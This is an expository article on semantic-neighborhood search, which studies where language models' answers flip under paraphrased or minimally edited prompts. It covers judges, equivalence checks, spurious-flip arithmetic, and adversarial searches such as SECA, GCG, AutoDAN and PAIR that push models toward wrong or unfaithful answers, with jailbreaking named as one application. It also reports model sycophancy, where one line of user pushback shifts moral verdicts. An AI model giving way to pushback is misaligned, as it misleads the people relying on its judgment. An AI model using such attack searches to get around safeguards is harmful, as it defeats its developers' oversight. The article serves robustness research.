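# Semantic-neighborhood search: finding where a language model's behavior changes

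## Prompts, neighborhoods and behavioral boundaries

Semantic-neighborhood search is a method for studying how a language model's behavior depends on its input. An investigator starts from one prompt, generates others close to it in meaning, runs the model on them, and looks for where the behavior changes, such as from a correct answer to a wrong one or from refusal to compliance. The name is an umbrella term for versions of this procedure that researchers have developed, largely separately and with different vocabularies, for jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), robustness certification (proving that small edits cannot alter an output), counterfactual explanation (finding which detail of an input the output depended on) and capability elicitation (bringing out abilities that an ordinary test misses).

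### From a prompt to a behavior rate

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it responds, including the user's question and any standing instructions from the developer. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns these next-token scores into probabilities. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the response grows one token at a time.

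The program can always take the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling has a setting called temperature. If s(w) is the score of token w, the University of Washington lecture *Large Language Models* gives its probability at temperature T as

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the top token leads the runner-up by one point of score. At T = 1 it is about 2.7 times as likely, at T = 0.5 about 7.4 times, and at T = 2 only about 1.6 times. Low temperatures therefore bring sampling close to greedy decoding, while high ones spread the choice over many tokens.

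With sampling, a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a single response describes its behavior poorly. For a recognizable behavior, such as refusing or giving the answer 12, the behavior rate p(x) is the probability that the model shows that behavior on prompt x. An investigator estimates this rate by running the prompt many times and counting how often the behavior appears. Everything except the prompt has to stay fixed. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, held the model, the task input, the decoding procedure and the output format constant and varied only the instructions, so they could attribute differences in behavior to the wording.

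Counting behaviors requires a judge, which is a model or rule that labels each response or decides whether two prompts mean the same thing. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade about 5,400 answers to word puzzles and had a person independently grade 240 of them. On the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the model and the person scored 0.90 to 0.93 on whether an answer was correct and 0.81 to 0.83 on the type of reasoning behind it. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, note that repeating runs reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove a judge's systematic biases.

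An investigator's access to a model also affects what they can measure. Black-box access, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it, allows a user to design inputs, query the system and analyze the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) and the gradients, which show how the output would respond to tiny changes. Grey-box access lies in between and can include next-token probabilities. These help in a search because the probability of a wrong answer may rise from 1% to 30% while the greedy answer stays right, and the investigator can use that rise to choose which edits to pursue. Not all papers use these labels the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts and tool traces,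 which a company holds when it deploys another firm's model.

### Neighborhoods, flips and the boundary band

The neighborhood of a starting prompt x₀ is the set of prompts that count as close to it under a stated rule or distance. With a distance d and a limit ε, it is the set of all prompts x for which d(x, x₀) ≤ ε. The distance might be the number of changed words or the gap between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The rule might instead include any prompt that a judge accepts as a paraphrase of x₀. Each choice gives a different neighborhood, and therefore a different answer to how near the boundary is.

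A flip is a change in the measured behavior between two neighboring prompts. The behavioral boundary is the place between nearby prompts where the most likely behavior changes, or where p(x) crosses a stated threshold such as 0.5. If a model gave one fixed response to each prompt, p(x) would always be 0 or 1, and a flip would place the boundary between two particular prompts. When outputs are random, p(x) may fall gradually over a series of small edits, for example from 0.95 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, with both behaviors appearing on the middle prompts. The boundary is then better thought of as a band of prompts on which behavior is mixed. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5, so a single deviating response is not evidence of a flip.

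Wang and colleagues built an evaluation method around this band. Their program searches for prompts that a given model passes about half the time. It runs each prompt 40 times and treats pass rates between 0.20 and 0.80 as near the boundary. They describe the pass rate with a logistic curve, σ(θ − β) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))), where θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. The pass rate is 0.5 when the two are equal and reaches 0.20 or 0.80 when they differ by about 1.4 units, so the transition is gradual. Sampling error adds uncertainty about where a prompt falls on the curve. At a true rate of 0.5, 40 runs give a standard error of √(0.25/40), or about 0.079, so a prompt exactly on the threshold could plausibly produce an estimate anywhere from roughly 0.35 to 0.65.

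There is evidence that pushback changes a model's verdicts more when a case is close to the boundary, measured this way. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 verdicts from each model on each of 240 short moral vignettes. They scored every vignette by u = 1 − |2p̂ − 1|, where p̂ is the share of draws giving one of the two verdicts. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all draws agree, and it is algebraically the same as the reward that steers the search of Wang and colleagues. They then replayed the model's answer with one line of pushback from the user, and compared the result with a replay that lacked the line. Averaged over ten commercial models, an opposing opinion moved verdicts by about 40 percentage points more on vignettes near the boundary than on those where all 21 draws had agreed. One of the ten models did not shift on either group. However, 21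 agreeing draws are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a minority verdict that appears up to 13% of the time.

### Four cases

Whether a flip is desirable depends on the edit that caused it. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with the prompt "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", whose answer is 12. Changing it to "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is a meaning-preserving edit, because the question and the right answer stay the same. Replacing 2p with 3p is a meaning-shifting edit, a small and deliberate change to what the prompt says, and the right answer becomes 8. Most similarity measures would place "24 = 3p" very close to the original, so *SECA* requires a separate equivalence check before counting a prompt as a rewording.

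For a model that answers the starting prompt correctly, the two kinds of edit and the two possible outcomes combine as follows.

| Edit to "24 = 2p" | The answer stays 12 | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, meaning kept | Desirable | Failure: over-sensitivity |
| Changed to "24 = 3p" | Failure: over-stability | Desirable, if the new answer is 8 |

The condition in the last cell is needed because a model that changed its answer from 12 to 9 would have reacted to the edit and still be wrong. The names of the two failures come from *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018), which tested dialogue systems with "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" edits.

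Over-sensitivity is easy to miss in average scores. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software service for making harmless-looking edits, reports tests on multiple-choice science questions that changed only the wording of the question, not the answer options. One type of edit, which substitutes easily confused words, changed around fifty answers on each model. Net accuracy stayed almost the same because the answers that became wrong were roughly offset by others that became right.

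Over-stability is even harder to notice, because the model's behavior doesn't change. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, mostly because they kept giving clever answers. Human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. The better the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the better they did on it and the worse they did on its altered version. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode,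 so we can't assume the figures hold for systems that reason at length before answering.

Reasoning appears to help with edits like the one from 2p to 3p. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports an experiment that changed one number in school mathematics problems that a model could already solve without writing out its reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model working in English still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the edited problems when it had to answer immediately, and on 20% when it could reason first. These figures are upper limits on how often the model wrongly repeated the old answer, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the right answer. On paraphrased problems, the same model gave the right answer at least once in ten attempts 81% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

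Programming tasks gave a less encouraging result. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped pivotal words such as "max" and "min" in 50 coding problems and ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problem. When they kept the original function name, only 54% of the programs by mid-2025 models departed from the old solution, and the variants sold as reasoning models did no better. That figure probably overstates how often the models adapted, because any program that failed the old tests counted as having adapted, and 8 to 15% of the unedited problems had also produced failing programs.

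Training a model to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examined image classifiers trained to ignore small changes to handwritten digits. The researchers altered digits slightly by hand so that people saw a different digit, and a state-of-the-art robust network agreed with the human label only 12% of the time. More robust networks disagreed more often. A search that tests only rewordings with the same meaning would give a perfect score to a model that ignores its input, so it also needs edits that change the meaning.

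### Origins in images and in language tests

The search for the smallest change that flips an output came from computer vision. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation often made a second network trained on different data misclassify the image too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such inputs as the result of small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. Images suit this work because pixels are numbers, so researchers can measure the size of a change directly, for instance by the largest shift in any single pixel. People do not see changes below some size.

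Text has no scale on which small edits reliably preserve meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) therefore defined an adversary by meaning instead of edit size, as a text x′ that means the same as x but gets a different prediction from the model. Their program produced paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back, queried the model as a black box, and generalized the changes in prediction into replacement rules. Contracting "What is" to "What's" turned about 1% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers into wrong ones. Doubling the question mark did so for 3%, and in one case changed the model's answer for the length of the Rhine from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000". Retraining a visual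 question-answering model on examples altered by such rules cut its errors on altered questions from 12.6% to 1.4%, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits that changed the correct labels of test items. For example, a caption describing "two similarly-colored" dogs becomes false of its picture when "two" is changed to "three". They called this almost the methodological opposite of an adversarial example, in which the model's decision changes but the correct label does not. They defined the local decision boundary around a test item x as the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x, together with their correct labels, and a contrast set as any sample from it. A model passes only if it labels every member of the sample correctly. Performance fell on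 all ten datasets they edited this way, by up to 25% in some cases. The task determines the boundary in their definition, so contrast sets test whether the model's own behavioral boundary matches it near a given item.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that failing the test shows a model's boundary is in the wrong place, but passing doesn't prove the boundary is correct, since nobody can label every nearby input.

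### Upper and lower limits on the distance

The same one-sidedness applies to any search for a boundary. Let D be the distance from x₀ to the nearest input on which the behavior differs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call D the minimum adversarial distortion and set out the logic for classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Finding an input at distance r on which the behavior differs proves that D ≤ r, however crude the search, and finding a closer one lowers this upper limit. If the model samples its outputs, the difference must hold up over repeated runs. Failed attempts to find such an input do not establish a lower limit on D, because a lower limit is a claim about every input within some distance.

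A failed search leaves most of a prompt's neighborhood unchecked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt has about half a million neighbors that differ from it in one token, and more than a hundred billion that differ in two. Ten thousand rewordings without a flip are a tiny sample of these, biased toward the kinds of rewording that the method used to generate them tends to produce. If the model's outputs are fixed, checking every neighbor would establish whether any of them causes a flip, but that amounts to a proof by exhaustion. In practice, a lower limit on the distance to the nearest flip comes from a mathematical certificate, such as a proof that the model's margin cannot shrink to zero within a given distance, called the certified radius. The margin is the difference between the model's scores for its preferred answer and the next best.

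There is usually a gap between the two limits. Computing D exactly is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, as *PROVEN* (2018) notes, which makes it impractical for large networks. For small networks that read handwritten digits, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports proven lower limits 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper limits found by attack, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. A statistical estimate can't replace the missing proof. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) points to an estimated lower limit that was often higher than a known upper limit, which is impossible for a true lower limit.

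The paper adds that D gives little information about how common flips are. One prompt may have only a single rewording two words away that flips the answer, while for another prompt, half of all rewordings at that distance may flip it. Both prompts have the same D, but a user would encounter flips far more often with the second.

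## Generating nearby prompts and checking their meaning

To search a neighborhood, an investigator has to generate variants of the starting prompt and check which ones keep its meaning. Both steps sometimes fail. If a rewrite accidentally changes the question and the check misses it, a model that correctly gives a new answer appears to have made a mistake.

### Edit operators

An edit operator is a rule or instruction for turning one prompt into another. The table applies the main operators to a test sentence from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of software that compares texts for meaning. The sentence is "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness."

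| Operator | Edited sentence | Intended effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Withold the stduy drug from any participant who reports chest tightness | None |
| Formatting | The original with five line breaks before and after it | None |
| Synonyms | Withhold the trial medication from any participant who reports chest tightness | None |
| Syntax | If a participant reports chest tightness, withhold the study drug | None |
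| Full paraphrase | Nobody who says their chest feels tight should get the study drug | None |
| Tone | Please make sure to withhold the study drug from anyone who reports chest tightness | None |
| One fact | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Reverses the instruction |
| One circumstance | Withhold the study drug from any participant over 65 who reports chest tightness | Narrows the instruction |

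Character and formatting edits are the easiest to automate. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much small prompt changes affect models, adds typos and stray spaces, splits and merges words, deletes function words, and pads prompts with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Even these edits can change a question's meaning. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

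Synonym substitution is riskier, because few words are interchangeable in every context. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) examined two programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. One program changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

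Researchers now mostly use a language model to vary syntax and tone. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model either one randomly chosen tip per paraphrase, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or one of seven tones, including formal, casual and supportive. Changing the tone can easily affect the content, since a polite version of an order may turn "must" into "should". A full paraphrase gives the model even more freedom. Liang and colleagues list successive rewordings of the question "What is the wild progenitor of maize?", one of which asks for "the most significant progenitor of contemporary maize". The answer is probably the same, but the rewording drops "wild" and implies that maize has several progenitors.

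Edits that change a sentence's meaning need more control. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes them on a graph that represents who does what to whom in the sentence. Its five operators add a negation, swap two roles, remove a detail, substitute an antonym, or replace a term with a more general one. For example, replacing "penguins" with "birds" turns the true statement "penguins can't fly" into the false statement "birds can't fly".

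Whether an edit counts as preserving meaning also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues point out that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Adding a persona to an exam question meets that standard, but adding "I am a nurse" to a question about drug doses might not, because a model could reasonably respond differently to a nurse.

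### Measures of closeness

Edit distance counts the character or word changes needed to turn one text into another. It is exact and takes little compute, but it tracks meaning poorly. Frias compared texts by word overlap, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, while faithful restatements in new words averaged about 0.06. A cutoff anywhere between those values would accept the reversals and reject the restatements.

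Embedding similarity is supposed to solve this problem. It is usually the cosine of the angle between two texts' embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. But embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as meaning, which is why pairs like "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" come out close. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a measured example, a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. A version that differed in two words and was still affirmative scored 0.96 against it. Inserting "not" gave a score of 0.98.

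Frias tested a working system's guard, which was meant to flag rewrites that had drifted from the original instruction. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. The guard's cutoff was a similarity score of 0.60, and all 56 scored at least 0.83, including the reversal in the table above, which scored 0.96. Some other embedding models did better when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap. Given one of each, the best two models scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90% of the time. However, the best cutoff shifted with the amount of overlap, so no single cutoff worked well. The samples were small, with ten pairs per condition, and there was only one annotator.

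Researchers still rely on such thresholds. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a similarity above 0.95 as confirmation that two medical questions are paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues cite an average similarity of 0.962 in support of their edits. Scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, but reversals of meaning can score this high too.

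Two-way entailment means that each text follows from the other. Both directions matter because "the patient is a 60-year-old nurse" entails "the patient is a nurse", so a one-way check would accept a rewrite that drops the age. In practice a small model estimates the probability of entailment, and Faghih and colleagues require at least 0.75 in each direction. Applying this test to prompts is somewhat awkward because a question is neither true nor false. Entailment models also don't always work as well on new material. One that Frias tried scored 0.83 at separating faithful rewrites from altered ones on one set of texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 on a set written separately.

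A language model acting as judge can apply a more detailed standard. Liang and colleagues use a judge that accepts a reworded question only if it meets five conditions: each version entails the other, the new one adds nothing beyond the original and its answer options, it omits nothing essential, it keeps the meaning, and it has the same correct answer. The judge also sees the correct answer, which makes its task easier. But *SPARTA* (2025), which rewords instructions for image-analysis models, reports that language-model judges often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles, and often missed changes in capitalization and final punctuation. It therefore accepts only paraphrases that receive the judge's top score, and checks punctuation with a simple text-matching rule.

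Human annotation is the usual standard for checking the other measures, but the result depends on the question people answer. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ in only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. When they instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, the two synonym programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both well below 4, which means "agree". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave its validators a list of changes to reject, including a flipped negation, a changed number or name, a reversed comparison, and a swapped subject and object. For prompts, the most useful question may be whether two prompts require the same task, which *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked its annotators. They agreed with each other well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.78).

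### How often the checks are wrong

Liang and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators. The judge accepted every rewording that either annotator considered equivalent, which is a recall of 1.00. Its precision, the share of accepted rewordings that the annotator also considered equivalent, was only 0.77 against one annotator and 0.68 against the other. These scores would fit a sample of 52 pairs, of which the judge accepted 31 and the annotators 24 and 21. With so few accepted pairs, the higher precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.89. Liang and colleagues also report almost no equivalence errors among their final prompts, but they measured this with the same judge that had filtered them.

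Faghih and colleagues obtained better figures with a longer series of filters. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then applied a judge and the two-way entailment test. Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the outcome on 92.4% of school mathematics problems, 94.6% of competition mathematics problems, and 96.9% and 98.0% of questions in two factual datasets. These pairs had probably all passed the filters, in which case the figures measure precision, and between 2 and 8% of accepted paraphrases changed the question. Some errors may have occurred because the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote and judged the paraphrases. Requiring a second model to agree raised the figure for school mathematics to about 97.7%, but reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.4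 with GPT-5.4-mini.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which paraphrased models' written reasoning, also found that paraphrases kept their meaning less often in mathematics than in factual material. A GPT-5.1 judge rated 98% of the science paraphrases equivalent to the originals, compared with 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. When the researchers inspected the paraphrases, they found that the more intricate arguments had occasionally lost subtle steps.

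The figures in *Brittlebench* look better than any of these. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 prompts with typos, deleted function words, or split or merged words. It found that the edit had damaged the question in only five, a failure rate of 0.2%. Three experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with one another on 89% of cases and with the judge on 94%. Since the judge accepted almost every edit, it probably disagreed with the experts mostly on edits that they rejected. In that case, the true failure rate could be much closer to 6% than to 0.2%.

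Romanou and colleagues used a five-point quality scale for full paraphrases, and about 98% of human ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and judged them. Its scores matched the rounded human average 83% of the time, but their rank correlation with the human scores was only moderate (0.45). Because nearly every paraphrase got a high rating, the 83% agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o can pick out the few bad ones.

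### Spurious flips

Errors in a few percent of the paraphrases a checker accepts can badly distort the measured flip rate. Suppose the checker accepts 1,000 paraphrases, of which 50 change the meaning. A good model should usually respond differently to those, so suppose its answer flips on 80% of them, or 40. If its answer also flips on 4% of the other 950, or 38, the investigator will count 78 flips and report a rate of 7.8%, nearly double the true rate of 4%. Just over half of those flips (40 of 78) are spurious, because the model was right to change its answer.

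In general, if e is the share of accepted paraphrases that change the meaning, f the flip rate on those, and g the flip rate on the rest, then the spurious share of all flips is

e·f / (e·f + (1 − e)·g).

The next table keeps f at 80%. The rows for 2% and 8% correspond to the range Faghih and colleagues found, and the row for 23% corresponds to the better of the two precision figures for Liang and colleagues' judge.

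| Accepted paraphrases that change the meaning | Spurious share of flips if 4% of valid paraphrases flip | Spurious share if 1% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 62% |
| 5% | 51% | 81% |
| 8% | 63% | 87% |
| 23% | 86% | 96% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. A stronger model flips less often on valid paraphrases, so the checker's mistakes account for a larger share of its flips. The data of Faghih and colleagues fit this pattern. They measured how often the label on a model's original answer, such as correct or incorrect, differed from the majority label across the paraphrases. When they added GPT-5 as a second judge, this rate on school mathematics fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for the much weaker Llama 3 8B. The second judge may also have removed some difficult but valid paraphrases, so spurious flips may not account for the whole drop.

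The share of flips in which the rewrite changed the meaning also depends on whether the rewrites were chosen to cause flips. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images, using paraphrases that had not been chosen this way. Of 114 flips, ten (9%) came from rewrites that changed or inverted the clinical question. The proportion was much higher in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), where people replaced words to make a classifier change its label. Independent annotators found that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment. Changing the meaning is an easy way to cause a flip, so a search that keeps every edit that causes one will collect edits whose change in meaning the checker missed. When Morris and colleagues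 tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar check to one synonym program, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, though the stricter settings may also have blocked some valid edits.

Comparing several models' results can help find faulty paraphrases. If nearly all models fail on the same item, the item may be wrong. *FormInv* (2026) applied this test to the 129 groups of questions in a published mathematics benchmark and found four mislabeled paraphrases. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because it had been getting credit on faulty items that other models missed. The test can't distinguish a bad paraphrase from a weakness that all models share, and it misses faulty paraphrases that only one model fails on.

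### The generator's influence on the neighborhood

Even with a perfect checker, the search mostly covers wordings that the generator tends to produce. For this reason, Faghih and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound on instability. Their overlap filter also excludes rewordings close to the original text, so they would usually miss a flip caused by a small change such as "What is" to "What's".

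The generator's instructions also affect which prompts it produces. Liang and colleagues assemble theirs at random from lists of phrases. The 13 styles they list include "sophisticated", "expressive" and "linguistically rich", but none that would make a question shorter, plainer or clumsier. The researchers found that the prompts that misled models tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals, and took this as a clue to why models fail. Some of that difference must come from the instructions, and a generator told to write curt questions might have found different kinds of failures.

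Generated paraphrases may also be easier for models to handle than what people write. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing by GPT-4o lowered most models' performance much less than typos did. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be more robust to rewording than to typos, but also that a language model may standardize the language or produce text that other models handle well. Only a comparison with paraphrases written by people could distinguish between these explanations.

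### Checking that only one thing changed

When an edit is meant to change a prompt's meaning, the check has to confirm that the edit made the intended change and no other. If replacing "nurse" with "student" also makes the prompt longer and more formal, any of the three changes could have caused a flip in the model's behavior.

Counting edits doesn't settle this, because one change of fact can require several changes of wording. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) notes that removing a sensitive attribute from a long text requires changing every reference to it consistently. A rewrite that alters only one word may leave a contradiction. Editing a graph of the meaning is more precise, but *Sentence Smith* notes that its operator for removing a detail can accidentally delete a negation and so reverse the sentence's meaning.

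Another approach is to specify in advance what a rewrite must preserve. Shin and Sala (2026) do this in *VoirDire*, a method for testing whether judges respond to superficial features of a text. For instance, an instruction to make an answer more concise also requires the rewriter to keep the answer's claims, sentiment and numbers. A program then discards rewrites that fail automatic checks. This approach only protects against side effects that someone has thought of.

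Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how large unforeseen changes can be. They studied reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, and asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else. In one test the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers had added typos to the reviews that began with vowels. GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the opening, and the score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone who compared only the scores before and after the rewrite would conclude that the reward model penalizes initial vowels.

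The researchers correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o changes the attribute, then changes it back in the rewritten text, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites are free of typos, and in this case both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared. As the researchers added more typos, this estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate based on a single rewrite moved further from zero.

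The proof that this works assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. The second assumption is doubtful for behavior rates. On the S-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues use for pass rates, the same side effect changes the rate much more for a prompt near 0.5, close to the boundary, than for one near 0 or 1. Comparing log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), could reduce the problem by straightening the curve, but estimating them would take many samples for prompts where the behavior is very rare or nearly certain.

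## Search procedures for finding a boundary

A neighborhood contains too many prompts to test them all, so an investigator needs a procedure that chooses which ones to try based on the objective. Some procedures look for the nearby prompt on which the model is most likely to fail. Others look for prompts on which the model shows the behavior about half the time, or sample across the whole neighborhood to map how the behavior varies.

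Suppose a question has 1,000 valid rewordings. A model answers wrongly 2% of the time on 900 of them, 50% of the time on 90, and 95% of the time on the other ten. A successful worst-case search returns one of the ten. This shows that the model nearly always fails on some rewording, but not whether there are ten such rewordings or 500. A search for rewordings on which the model fails about half the time returns some of the 90, which locates the boundary but doesn't reveal the ten. A random sample of 100 rewordings gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, which is about 7%, but it misses all ten of the worst rewordings about a third of the time.

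Quality-diversity methods are a compromise between searching for the worst case and sampling. They keep the strongest prompt found in each of many categories, which shows where failures exist but not how common they are.

### SECA and the worst case

SECA, the method of Liang and colleagues, looks for a rewording of a multiple-choice question that makes a chosen wrong answer as likely as possible. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model's next token should be a letter. The score of a rewording is the log probability of the wrong letter that the model found most likely on the original question. Reading that probability requires grey-box access. The search then runs as follows:

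1. The program starts with three copies of the original question as its candidates.
2. A small, cheap model (GPT-4.1-Nano) writes three rewordings of each candidate.
3. The program scores each rewording on the target model and discards any that does not beat the best score so far.
4. A stronger model (GPT-4.1-Mini) checks whether each remaining rewording is equivalent to the original question.
5. The program keeps the three highest-scoring prompts, old or new, and returns to step 2. It stops after 30 rounds, or earlier if the score passes a set threshold.

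Scoring rewordings before checking them saves money, because the program runs the more expensive checker only on those that improve the score. The checker compares each rewording with the original question instead of the version before it, which helps prevent small shifts in meaning from building up over 30 rounds. The program scores at most 270 rewordings per question.

Liang and colleagues tested SECA on 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They kept only questions for which all seven target models gave the right answer the highest probability. They ran each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. A run counted as a success if the model chose a wrong option and a judge found its explanation false or unfaithful to the question. The table gives the share of questions with at least one successful run, for three of the models on a subset of 218 questions.

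| Target model | Original question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 80% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 81% | 10% |

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is an older attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. It did worse than no attack because it began by appending a nonsense suffix, which made the wrong answer so much less likely that 300 steps of optimization did not bring its probability back to the original level. The comparison therefore reflects GCG's bad starting point more than the merits of either search.

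Success within 30 trials is also a lenient standard. A prompt with a failure rate of only 5% has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 trials, so a success doesn't mean that the model's usual answer has changed. Single-trial results are more informative. Averaged over the 16 subjects, SECA's rewordings for Llama 3.2 3B succeeded within 30 trials on 81% of questions, but in only 23% of single trials. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the rates were 35% and 25%. On the questions where GPT-4.1-Nano failed at all, it therefore failed about 70% of the time on average, so the search had probably crossed the boundary on many of them. Llama failed only about 28% of the time on such questions, which suggests that the search mostly made an occasional error more frequent.

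A search can also raise the score a lot without reaching the boundary. On clinical questions, SECA raised the log probability of GPT-4o-Mini's wrong answer by an average of 9.2, which multiplies the probability by about 10,000, but on 54% of those questions the model never failed in 30 trials. Success against GPT-4 also varied by subject, from 0% in clinical knowledge to 86% in computer science, although there were only six or seven questions per subject on average.

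As with any search that selects for flips, some of the successes probably come from rewordings whose change of meaning the checker missed.

### Open-ended answers

SECA needs a single wrong answer letter as its target, which open-ended questions don't have. It is also hard to apply to models that reason before answering, because the letter then comes after a passage of unpredictable length. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) adapted SECA to questions that a model must answer from a supplied document. When they could read the model's token probabilities, they scored each rewording by the probability of the response "Unable to answer". When they could see only responses, a judge graded each response on five yes-or-no criteria, and the total was the rewording's score.

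For questions whose documents contradict common knowledge, the judge-guided version reduced the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that were faithful to the document from 72% with the original questions to 22% with the rewordings. On a broader and easier dataset, the share fell from 100% to 76%. Two people checked a sample of 150 examples and agreed fairly well with the judge on whether questions were equivalent (kappas of 0.68 and 0.64), and better on whether answers were faithful (0.80 and 0.86).

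Sharma and colleagues also compared several searches under the same final equivalence check. The next table shows how often each search turned a faithful answer into an unfaithful one for Llama 3.1 8B on the documents that contradict common knowledge.

| Search | How it changes the question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Replaces words with synonyms | 11% |
| GCG | Replaces words, guided by gradients | 24% |
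| PAIR | A model revises the question after reading a judge's feedback | 32% |
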